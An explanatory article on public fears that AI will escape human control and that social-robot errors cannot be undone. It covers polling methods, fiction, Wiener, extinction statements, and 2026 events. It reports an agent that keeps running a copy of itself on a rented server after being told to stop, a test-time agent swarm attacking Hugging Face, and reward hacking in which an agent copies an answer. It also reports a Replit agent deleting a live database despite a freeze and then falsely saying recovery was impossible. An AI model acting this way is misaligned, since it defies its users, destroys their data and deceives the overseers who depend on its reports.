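# Public fears that AI will escape human control and that errors in social robots cannot be undone

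## What the two fears are and how surveys measure them

In surveys about artificial intelligence (AI), people repeatedly express two fears. One is that an AI system will stop obeying the people who made it or run it. The other is that a machine working among people, such as a robot in a care home, will go wrong and do harm that nobody can reverse. Large majorities say they worry about control when pollsters ask them directly, but when people have to choose among concerns, they often put others first, such as job loss or fraud. Some of that gap may reflect what people believe, and some comes from how survey questions work.

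### Loss of control

The first fear is usually called loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI (systems such as chatbots that can handle many kinds of task), uses the term for scenarios in which one or more such systems "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". This strict definition excludes today's chatbots giving wrong or unwanted answers, because the scenarios require far more capable systems that actively undermine human oversight. It also leaves out what researchers call passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose their own say.

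Other researchers define loss of control more broadly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the passive kind and requires only that there be "no clear path to regaining control". In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that writers on the subject rarely define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control gradually, through AI far weaker than a superintelligence (a system well beyond human ability), and even if the AI gains no control itself.

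Poll questions seldom include this much detail. Under a looser definition that fits public discussion, people lose control of an AI system when it acts outside the direction of those responsible for it and they cannot readily regain that direction. In one hypothetical case, a small firm gives the job of chasing unpaid invoices to an AI agent, a system that works through a task over many steps with software tools and little human input. The owner tells it to stop, but it has already started a second copy of itself on a rented server. The copy keeps writing to customers, and nobody at the firm knows where to find it. The firm will probably sort this out within days, so the case does not meet the strict definition, but most people would say the owner had lost control.

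### Uncorrectable errors and social robots

An uncorrectable error is a fault in a deployed system (one in use outside the laboratory that built it) that nobody can repair, or whose harm nobody can undo. Engineers can often fix the software without undoing the damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* documents a failure in which an AI agent exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside company's tool. A developer might patch such an agent, but the user still cannot be sure that no copy of the image survives.

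The fear is often about social robots, which are physical robots built to interact with people, for example as companions, carers, tutors or receptionists. *What Makes a Robot Social?* (Henschel, Laban and Cross, 2021) found no definition that the whole field accepts, but the common ones all include a physical body, some autonomy and social interaction with humans. *The Design Space of Social Robots* (2018) quotes a 2004 definition, which adds that the robot follows the norms of behaviour its users expect. A few researchers would include chatbots, but most scientific definitions require a body, according to *Health Care Social Robots in the Age of Generative AI*. One example of a social robot is Pepper, a humanoid that reminded shoppers of the new hygiene rules at a German supermarket checkout in April 2020.

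### Why the two fears are separate

A system can escape human control without a coding fault. Its software may run as written, but its training may have left it with goals that conflict with its developers' intentions, which researchers call misalignment. People may also release a highly autonomous system on purpose, a route that the *Singapore Consensus* lists alongside the others. In the opposite case, a care robot obeys every command but misjudges a resident's weight because of a faulty sensor, drops her and breaks her hip. It stops as soon as a nurse tells it to, but the injury has already happened. A working off switch addresses much of the fear of losing control but rather little of the fear of errors that cannot be undone, since the harm may come before anyone uses the switch. Both problems can occur in one machine if the fault disables the switch.

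Surveys have sometimes asked about the two fears separately. GovAI's *Appendix B*, the questionnaire and results of a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI by a research centre for AI governance, has one item on AI systems that do the jobs they are programmed to do but act against their users' values, for instance by physically harming someone. Another item covers the failure of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids or hospital networks, and also mentions the death of a tenth or more of humanity. About 46% of respondents gave the first problem at least a 60% chance of affecting large numbers of Americans within ten years, and 37% said the same of the second. This gap doesn't show that people found disobedient machines more plausible than broken ones, because respondents may have been reacting to the mention of mass death. The first item also doesn't quite describe loss of control,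 because a system can act against its users' values and still stop when they tell it to.

### Four things that polls often mix

A poll about an AI risk can measure how likely people think an event is, how bad they think it would be, how worried they feel about it, or how high they rank it against other concerns. Headlines tend to call all of these fear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity. A survey respondent can likewise answer "unlikely", "catastrophic" and "very worried" without contradiction.

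GovAI asked Americans about the likelihood and severity of global risks separately, and the order of the risks differed between the two. Each respondent saw five of fifteen risks, estimated the chance of each within ten years, and then judged how large the damage would be. About 62% gave large-scale cyber attacks at least a 60% chance, against 33% for the use of weapons of mass destruction. But 69% expected severe or catastrophic effects from the weapons, against 61% from the cyber attacks, so the data could support calling either one the greater fear. For harmful consequences of AI, 28% gave at least a 60% chance and 35% expected severe or catastrophic effects. Both figures are fairly low, though they date from years before most people had used a chatbot.

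Neither of those numbers measures worry, which is a feeling. Between March 31 and April 2, 2026, the online polling company YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adult citizens which words described their feelings about advances in AI. Of these, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". The question named no danger, so it doesn't show what the 47% were concerned about. Academic research can be similarly imprecise. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, nearly 60% of which relied on surveys. They noted that the field often uses perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust interchangeably, although the terms mean different things.

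A fear's rank is a separate measure because it depends on what else the person worries about. Researchers use the term "salience" for how readily a concern comes to mind and how high it ranks among other concerns.

### Rating questions

A rating question asks how worried a person is about one named risk. Its weakness is acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* notes that less educated and less informed respondents are more prone to this bias. The experiments in *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* found it in true-or-false questions, in agreement scales and even in questions that asked for a probability, with or without a cash reward for accuracy.

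Much of this evidence concerns statements that people accept or reject. A scale from "not at all worried" to "very worried" leaves less room for simply agreeing, so the bias may be smaller there. Still, the question presents a danger that respondents might not have raised themselves, and they can say they are very worried about ten risks in a row without having to rank them.

The wording of a question also affects the answers. Pew Research Center found in January 2003 that 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Answers to a question about AI that "acts on its own" and one about AI that "acts on its own to harm people" could plausibly differ by as much.

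### Ranking questions

A ranking question makes people choose or order a limited number of risks from a list. This keeps them from calling every risk a top worry, but the result depends on what is on the list. After the 2008 American presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was on a list of five issues, 58% chose it. When other voters answered in their own words, 35% named the economy and 43% gave an answer that was not on the list. The wording of the items also matters. In 2002, 34% said that President Bush should focus on foreign policy over domestic policy, but 52% chose "the war on terrorism" when that phrase replaced "foreign policy". People who fill in a form themselves also favour items near the top, so careful pollsters shuffle the order.

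As a compromise, some polls let people tick every item on a list that applies. Pew Research Center (2019) tested this format on 4,581 American adults. Half ticked items on a list of unpleasant experiences, such as losing a home to foreclosure, and the other half answered yes or no to each item. The two formats sometimes give very different estimates, and Pew now generally avoids the tick list because item-by-item answers tend to be more accurate.

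Rating and ranking questions can give different results without either being wrong. Suppose a pollster asks 100 people whether each of five AI risks worries them, and then asks which one worries them most.

| Risk (all figures invented) | Call themselves worried | Put it first | Put it first if job loss is not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 80 | 35 | – |
| Fraud | 78 | 25 | 37 |
| Misinformation | 75 | 20 | 28 |
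| Loss of control | 70 | 10 | 22 |
| Loss of privacy | 65 | 10 | 13 |

Seventy people say that loss of control worries them, and ten put it first. If those ten are among the seventy, then sixty people worry about control but worry more about something else. For example, a translator who has just lost her biggest client might be very worried about jobs and fairly worried about control, so she would be among the seventy but not the ten. The first column can add up to anything from 0 to 500 because people can report more than one worry, while the second always adds up to 100. A journalist could truthfully report either number, but the table rules out the claims that most people see loss of control as the greatest danger and that 90% do not care about it.

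The last column shows how the list of options affects the results. When job loss is left off the list, the 35 people who had chosen it must pick their next choice. Twelve of them pick loss of control, so its share more than doubles even though nobody has changed their mind.

### Open-ended questions

People answer an open-ended question in their own words, without a list of options. Ferrario and Stantcheva argue for this format in *Eliciting People's First-Order Concerns* because it does not prompt people to think of concerns that were not already on their minds. It is therefore the most direct measure of what comes to mind, which is one part of salience. The lack of prompting also makes answers sensitive to the news. If a poll goes out in a week of headlines about a voice-cloning fraud, more people will presumably write "fraud", including some who have a deeper, older worry. A low count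 for loss of control therefore means that few people thought of it when they answered, but most people could still be worried about it once someone brings it up.

Many people also skip open-ended questions or write very little, and Pew Research Center's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors* (2023) found that some groups skip them more often than others. Earlier questions affect the answers too. More people will mention rogue AI if the questionnaire has just asked about it, so Pew generally puts its open-ended questions near the beginning.

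### The margin of error

Even a perfect question leaves the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample, in which everyone in the population has the same chance of selection, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the share of people who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, a measure of how far the share in a sample typically strays from the share in the population. About 95 samples in 100 land within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. The margin is widest at p = 0.5. For the invented poll of 100 people it comes to about 9 points on the 70% and 6 points on the 10%, so chance could not account for the distance between them even in so small a sample.

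CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 2,051 American adults, conducted September 16–18, 2026, in which most said they worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. For a simple random sample of this size and an even split in answers, the 95% margin of error is about ±2.2 points, while CBS reports ±2.5.

The difference comes from weighting. A sample never quite matches the population, so pollsters count some respondents more than others until the sample matches on traits such as age, sex and education. A result that depends on a few heavily weighted people is less precise. In an earlier AI poll, in May, CBS News (2026) gave its formula for the margin of error as 100 × √((1 + CV²)/n), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The weights in that poll ran from 0.1 to 5.0, so one respondent could count fifty times as much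 as another. If CBS used the same formula in September, a margin of ±2.5 means that its 2,051 respondents gave roughly the same precision as a simple random sample of 1,600 people.

Weighting also reduces precision in panels that recruit by random selection. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adults from such a panel. The simple formula would give a margin of error of ±2.7 points, but the centre reports ±3.5. The margin is about five points for each half of the sample, or about 660 people, so poll comparisons between age groups or parties are less precise than results for the full sample.

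None of these margins accounts for who joins an online panel. YouGov lets anyone sign up and then chooses whom to invite to each survey. YouGov (2026) says it draws a random target sample from the population, then looks for panel members who resemble the people in it on a large set of variables. This matching can correct for age or education, but not for a trait missing from the variables. CBS News says its margin leaves out selection bias in who joins the panel and who responds. Pew Research Center gives an example in which, with a margin of ±3 points and a bias of +10 points, estimates would usually fall 7 to 13 points above the true value.

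YouGov found such a bias when it reviewed its polling error in the British election of 2015. It had sampled from people who had completed an earlier political survey, which left out panel members with less interest in politics and probably made the error worse. AI polls could have a similar bias, because people who answer online surveys for a company may be more at ease with technology than others of the same age and education. It is hard to guess whether that would make them less afraid of losing control of AI, or more afraid because they follow the subject.

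## How fiction, researchers and the press have described the danger

### The disobedient creation

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in Prague in 1921. In the play, a company mass-produces artificial workers called robots, after the Czech word for forced labour. Buyers put them to work in factories and then in armies. The robots rise up and kill every human except a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. By then a character has burned the only instructions for making robots, so the robots cannot make more of themselves.

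Čapek's robots come to want things their makers never intended, but the makers are partly to blame. One of the company's scientists has secretly altered some of the robots, and its commercial director explains that the company kept making more because the whole world kept ordering them.

By the 1940s the American writer Isaac Asimov was tired of stories in which artificial beings turn on their makers. He called the fear behind them the "Frankenstein complex", after Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, and wrote about robots as engineered products with safeguards. His Three Laws of Robotics forbid a robot to harm people, require it to obey orders that don't conflict with that rule, and require it to protect itself unless doing so would break either rule. Trouble in the stories tends to come when a robot follows the laws in a situation its designers did not foresee.

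### Wiener's machine that acts too fast to stop

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), expressed the fear in technical terms. In the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that a machine can only do what people have put into it and so must stay under their command.

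His counterexample was a program that played checkers. A simple program of this kind scores each possible move as

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

where each f measures something about the resulting position, such as the value of the pieces or their freedom to move, and each w is the weight the program gives it. It plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also stops from time to time to look back over past games and work out which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reported, such a program could beat the person who had written it. The programmer had chosen what it could take into account but no longer decided how much each thing counted.

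Losing at checkers harms nobody, so Wiener's argument also depends on timing. He accepted that people might eventually understand anything a machine does, but perhaps only after it had finished. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he receives no signals about where his limbs are. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch but not know until too late that he should use it. In another example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner, who learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

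The damage in such a case is roughly the machine's speed multiplied by the human delay. If the factory makes 10,000 unsaleable bottles a day (an invented figure), a delay of 180 days means 1.8 million of them, and a factory a hundred times faster would make that many in under two days. The owner could melt the glass down, but Wiener's other example has no such remedy. He expected that learning machines would one day control weapons in a push-button war, and that they would have to train on war games because there would be too few real wars to learn from. If the game's scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive.

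From this he concluded, in the passage people still cite, that if a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people cannot step in before it is complete, they had better be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they want. This joins the two fears that surveys tend to separate. People can correct a badly chosen purpose along the way if they can interrupt the machine, or afterwards if they can reverse the result. If they can do neither, they have to get the purpose right at the start. This can go wrong even if the machine is not hostile, and the bottle factory would not count as loss of control under the strict definition.

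Wiener still accepted part of the older story. He compared machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both intelligent and subservient, and argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. He wrote that as machines improved, the takeover predicted by the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler came nearer, but he did not estimate how near it was.

### From Hawking to a one-sentence statement

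In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. He was answering an interviewer's question about the new software he used to speak, which involved a basic form of AI, the BBC reported in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He said advanced AI would "take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster, as the Associated Press quoted him in *Hawking* (2014), and that humans could not compete because biological evolution is slow. He thought existing systems posed no threat, according to CIO's *Stephen Hawking says AI could 'end human race'*.

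The entrepreneur Elon Musk had caused a stir that October by calling AI probably the biggest existential threat to humanity (a threat of extinction or permanent ruin). He suggested that governments regulate it. In his quoted remarks, Hawking explains how the disaster might happen but doesn't say who should prevent it.

The best-known warning of 2023 stated that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not explain how AI might cause extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement was kept short to overcome the difficulty people have in voicing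 concerns about the most severe risks.

Because the statement was a single sentence, it could unite people who disagreed about almost everything else, including whether the danger came from rogue systems or from people misusing obedient ones. But it did not assign anyone a specific task, and it was easy to exaggerate. The press release's headline put the risk itself "on scale with nuclear war", whereas the signatories had only called for similar priority. Critics objected that such warnings would distract from harms AI was already causing, a claim that researchers have since tested.

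Signatories of an October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supported it and there was broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably. The dangers listed in the statement included mass unemployment, lost freedom and the erosion of human control, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). More than 50,000 people eventually signed, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety.

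### The builders' own warnings in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers issued a warning in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One version had 1,171 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The danger they described was close to Hawking's scenario, but it seemed near. They wrote that their employers believed they might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

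They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask their employers to stop. Their reason was competition, which Axios described in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors and may not make anyone safer. If this describes the industry accurately, restraint by individual companies will not last, and an outside party has to make all of them hold back.

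Press accounts differed on how much the employees were asking for. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a story from the CNN wire, said they were urging the government to slow the pace of AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they wanted tools to slow development if that ever became necessary, which is closer to the letter's text. The Decoder stressed that the letter did not call for a stop or a pause, and that the signatories did not agree with each other. Their published comments support this. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" towards an intelligence explosion, while Laura Weidinger of Google wanted people to be intentional about how they introduce a technology that might prove as important as electricity.

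One signatory, Dario Amodei, soon went further. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI. One reason was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and this could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The other was that during a test in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

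He proposed three steps, each with a different party responsible:

- AI companies give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so that someone independent can check whether they follow their own safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
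- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei's forecast about the botnet is a judgement, and he offered no calculation for it. He also has a commercial interest in how people see the industry. Alberto noted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers saw the essay as a marketing ploy before Anthropic's stock market listing, while others saw it as a proposal far too weak for the danger. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

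In a November 2026 follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see its inner workings, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejected the idea that AI development is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and said the right choices could make the risk very small. He proposed legislation that would include speed limits on self-improvement, but still thought stopping or pausing AI was neither feasible nor desirable.

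The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepted that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones. But he objected that Anthropic's best practice is still "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, and that a company which races to build it in order to set a good example also makes others race. Both men think careless builders make things worse, but they disagree about whether careful ones would be enough, and nobody can settle that by testing safeguards on weaker systems.

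### Three ways to frame the same event

These texts blame different things when AI does harm. In some, the machine, like Čapek's robots, pursues its own aims against people's wishes. Others treat AI as a faulty product that does something its designers failed to foresee or prevent. A third group blames a reckless maker who knew the system was dangerous and hurried anyway.

The attack on Hugging Face fits all of these frames. An observer who thinks the agents had aims of their own will want research into how training shapes a model's goals, or will want no such models built. Someone who sees a faulty product will ask why the test environment failed to contain the agents, and will want better engineering, inspections and perhaps compensation. If the company was reckless, the remedy is a law or an agreement that changes its incentives.

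Writers often switch between frames without saying so. Amodei said the agents behaved like "a fanatically devoted collective", which gives the machines a motive, and in the same essay called it reckless to build AI too fast. State lawmakers similarly feared that researchers could not keep models from "going rogue", but traced a possible catastrophe to the companies' "rush to build" before solving the safety problems, in a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* called the attack an "experiment", a word that makes an unplanned breach sound intended.

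For Alberto, Amodei's worries would be reasonable whether the attacks came from "an uncontrollable technology" or from ordinary negligence. That is fair, but the distinction matters a great deal for deciding what to do next, and also for polling. A poll question about AI that acts on its own treats the machine as the source of the danger, but someone who mainly distrusts the companies may still answer that it worries them.

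### The objection that takeover is a fantasy

Some roboticists think the first of these frames is science fiction. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, wrote in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI appearing in the next few hundred years. He thought people were confusing real progress in one part of AI with the far harder task of building a machine that has intentions. On this view, a program can get better at labeling photographs without getting any closer to having intentions.

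The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to this kind of objection that same month. He argued that a machine could be dangerous without malice or consciousness if it were very good at achieving a goal its designers had specified badly. If the goal leaves out some of the things people care about, the machine may push those things to extremes whenever that helps it achieve the goal. For example, a system told only to shorten journey times has no reason to avoid hitting pedestrians. Wiener had made essentially the same argument about less capable machines.

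In response to Brooks's timescale of centuries, Russell recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The anecdote shows that experts can be badly wrong about timing, but not that Brooks was wrong.

The events of 2026 support Russell's point about malice, since agents attacked outside companies during a test and their behaviour can be explained without supposing that they hated anyone. These events don't show that a takeover is near, or even possible. The sceptics had a reasonable case about the systems of their day. Even Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree.

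### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

Famous warnings about AI are poor evidence of what newspapers usually print about it, because they are easy to find. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched every *New York Times* article from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than three million in total. They found over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers then read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about AI, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed.

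Optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. But the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from the 1980s. The boom in AI coverage after 2009 cannot explain this increase, because it is measured as a share of AI articles, not a count.

The trend is based on only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average. Fast and Horvitz counted a concern as present if just one of the three workers ticked it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Requiring two votes removed the errors but missed 41% of the genuine cases. If the single-vote rule had the same error rate for loss of control, around 44 of the 231 mentions would be mistakes. A rise of this size could remain after those mistakes were removed, but a few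 more paragraphs mentioning the concern in the 1980s would have made it look much smaller.

The researchers found a similar trend when they applied an automatic classifier to Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, which makes it less likely that the trend was a quirk of one newspaper. Still, neither source is a measure of public opinion, and some of the coverage reported what researchers were saying. One *Times* article from 2009 described computer scientists debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control, after a meeting that Horvitz himself had helped to lead.

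The list of concerns also limits what the study could find. It defined loss of control with film examples, such as Skynet, the computer network in the *Terminator* films, and had no entry for machines that break down or do irreversible damage by mistake. Yet the newspaper covered faulty machines early on. Among article summaries from before 1986, Fast and Horvitz found an early-1980s report of a factory worker killed by a robot arm. The data stop in 2016, years before millions of people used chatbots, so they show how the fear grew in one newspaper but little about current coverage.

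### The stories the British public knew

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal's *Scary Robots* (2019) reports a British survey of 1,078 members of an online panel, weighted to match the UK population. The 85% who had heard of AI read eight short claims about it in random order, four expressing hopes and four expressing the matching fears. For each claim, they said whether they had heard it before, rated their feelings from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and judged how likely it was to come true. The table counts scores of 1 to 3 as concerned and 8 to 10 as excited or likely.

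| Claim about AI, shortened (all figures in %) | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55 | 51 | 8 | 35 |
| Computers make daily life easier | 53 | 13 | 29 | 48 |
| Computers become more powerful than us | 44 | 45 | 7 | 30 |
| Smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30 | 34 | 17 | 42 |
| We come to prefer AI to human company | 20 | 51 | 8 | 18 |
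| Medicine lets us live forever | 19 | 21 | 25 | 19 |
| AI becomes the perfect friend | 16 | 30 | 11 | 18 |
| We become more machine than human | 13 | 38 | 8 | 12 |

The researchers called the claim about more powerful computers "Uprising". It was the third best known claim and worried many people, though somewhat fewer than the claims about replacement and about preferring AI to human company. Only a fifth had heard the claim about preferring AI, but half found it concerning. So a story doesn't have to be well known to worry people, which is evidence against the idea that the public's fears simply come from films.

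The wording of the claims makes the comparison rough. The Uprising claim does not mention disobedience or harm, and some people may have pictured a computer that is merely better at sums. The claim about replacement combined work with friendship, which Cave and colleagues acknowledged as an oversight. None of the eight claims described a machine that does lasting damage through a fault. People also rated each claim separately rather than ranking them.

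622 people described AI in their own words before they saw the claims. A quarter of them mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction. About 8% expressed anxiety, either alongside a definition or instead of one, and many of those wrote just a word or two, such as "creepy".

Cave and colleagues asked whether people felt able to influence how AI develops. About 62% said they did not, and many of their explanations were about the people and companies making AI. One person wrote that companies would go ahead whatever individuals thought. Another thought governments were "too weak to reel in the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence".

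## Deployed systems that failed, and whether the damage could be undone

Wiener warned about machines whose actions are both fast and irrevocable. When a real system fails, it can take days to find out whether the damage is permanent, and the first reports are sometimes wrong.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. After nine days, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, according to SaaStr. The agent then reported that it had destroyed every version of the database and that recovery was impossible. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data by hand (Fortune, 2025).

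The agent had ignored its user's orders, but the error could be corrected. It might have become permanent if Lemkin had believed the agent and not checked, because platforms keep old versions of a database for a limited time. On one of Replit's current plans, the limit is seven days, according to Replit's *Data recovery*.

### The steps of a repair

Restoring the data left the agent able to delete it again. To correct a fault permanently, someone has to notice it, find its cause, write a fix, test the fix, deliver it to every affected unit and confirm that it worked. If each of these six steps independently succeeded 95% of the time (an invented figure), all six would succeed in 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of cases, so roughly one repair in four would fail.

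One example is the care robot that dropped a resident because of a faulty sensor. The staff may not notice a fault, because one fall looks like an accident and the resident may have moved. If each care home sees a single fall and none of them tells the maker, nobody can see the pattern.

Finding the cause of a failure is harder in a robot than in most products. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical design with three layers. Perception turns sensor readings into a picture of the surroundings, planning works out a path, and control turns the path into motor commands. Each layer relies on the one before, so a wrong sensor reading can lead to a bad movement, and an investigator may start by examining a motor that works perfectly. The layers may also come from different suppliers. In Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home*, a product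 liability lawyer argues that tracing a failure to one company's component may require forensic methods that did not exist five years ago.

A fix also has to reach every robot, but some will be offline or switched off, and some owners will delay the update. Somebody then has to check that each robot runs the new version and that the falls have stopped, preferably without relying on the robot's own report. After the SaaStr deletion, Replit separated test databases from live ones, made restoring data easier and started work on a planning-only mode for its agent. SaaStr, the customer, welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning-only mode would enforce a freeze, so it had confirmed only part of the repair.

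### Why a trained model is hard to fix

Engineers can sometimes trace a fault in an ordinary program to one line of code. A trained model's behaviour comes from weights that training adjusts, as in Wiener's checkers program, but it has millions or billions of them. Usually no single weight stands for "do not grip too hard", so engineers have no line to correct. Neupane and colleagues report that robot developers increasingly use this kind of training for movement too, rewarding actions that work and penalising those that don't.

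Faults can come from the rewards used in training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found its agents increasingly learned, during one training run, to probe and exploit parts of their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and that some of them earned rewards for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program got access to the original, copied the answer and received the reward for success. In such a case, the training code may have run exactly as written while the scheme repeatedly rewarded the wrong behaviour.

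The usual remedy is further training on examples of the right behaviour, but this moves weights that other behaviour also depends on. For a small training step, the effect on another task is approximately

change in error on the other task ≈ −η × (g₁ · g₂)

where η is the size of the step, g₁ lists how steeply the error on the faulty task rises as each weight increases, and g₂ lists the same for the other task. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If both tasks call for similar changes, the sum is positive and the fix helps both. If they pull the weights in opposite directions, repairing one makes the other worse.

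Suppose a robot with only two weights squeezes people's hands too hard. Let the gradient of its error be g₁ = (2, 1) for shaking hands and g₂ = (−1, 0.5) for holding a full cup, and let the learning rate η be 0.1. A training step to correct the handshake cuts the handshake error by about 0.1 × (2² + 1²) = 0.5 but raises the cup error by about 0.1 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.15, so the robot shakes hands more gently but spills more tea. Developers can limit this by mixing examples of the old tasks into the new training, but this protects only the behaviour they thought to include.

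Testing also can't rule out rare failures. If a robot completes n test lifts without dropping anyone, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 3,000 lifts without a drop, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. At that rate, a fleet of 500 robots, each doing 20 lifts a day, could drop about ten people a day. This calculation also assumes that the test lifts resemble real ones, but the tests may leave out residents who move unexpectedly.

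Some faults in trained models can still be fixed. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed (tricks that earn a reward in a way the trainers did not intend). It also says some still slip through (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Its claim about patching does not cover hacks that nobody noticed.

### When the maker is gone or does not answer

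The steps described so far all depend on somebody being there to carry them out. Embodied, an American company, made Moxie, an AI-powered companion robot for children. In December 2024 it announced that it was closing, and Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that the robots would probably stop working within days. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* explained that an investor had withdrawn at the last minute. Moxie could not function without the company's servers, repairs and warranties would end, and the company could not offer refunds. Parents lost several hundred dollars and had to explain the loss of the robot to their children, and Embodied supplied a letter to help them.

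Nothing was wrong with the Moxie robots themselves, so the shutdown was not an error in the usual sense, but it removed everyone who could have corrected one. A group of former engineers then worked on a partial rescue called OpenMoxie, which lets an owner run a substitute server on a home computer. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die* reports that it works only on robots that received a last official update before the servers closed on January 30, 2025, so a Moxie left unused that month cannot be restored this way.

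Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release*, the letter that announced the software, rules out technical support, updates and patches for the rescued robots, and sends owners with questions to a Reddit forum. If somebody finds a dangerous flaw in OpenMoxie, volunteers will have to fix it. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* described Moxie as the latest of several products whose makers had abruptly ended support.

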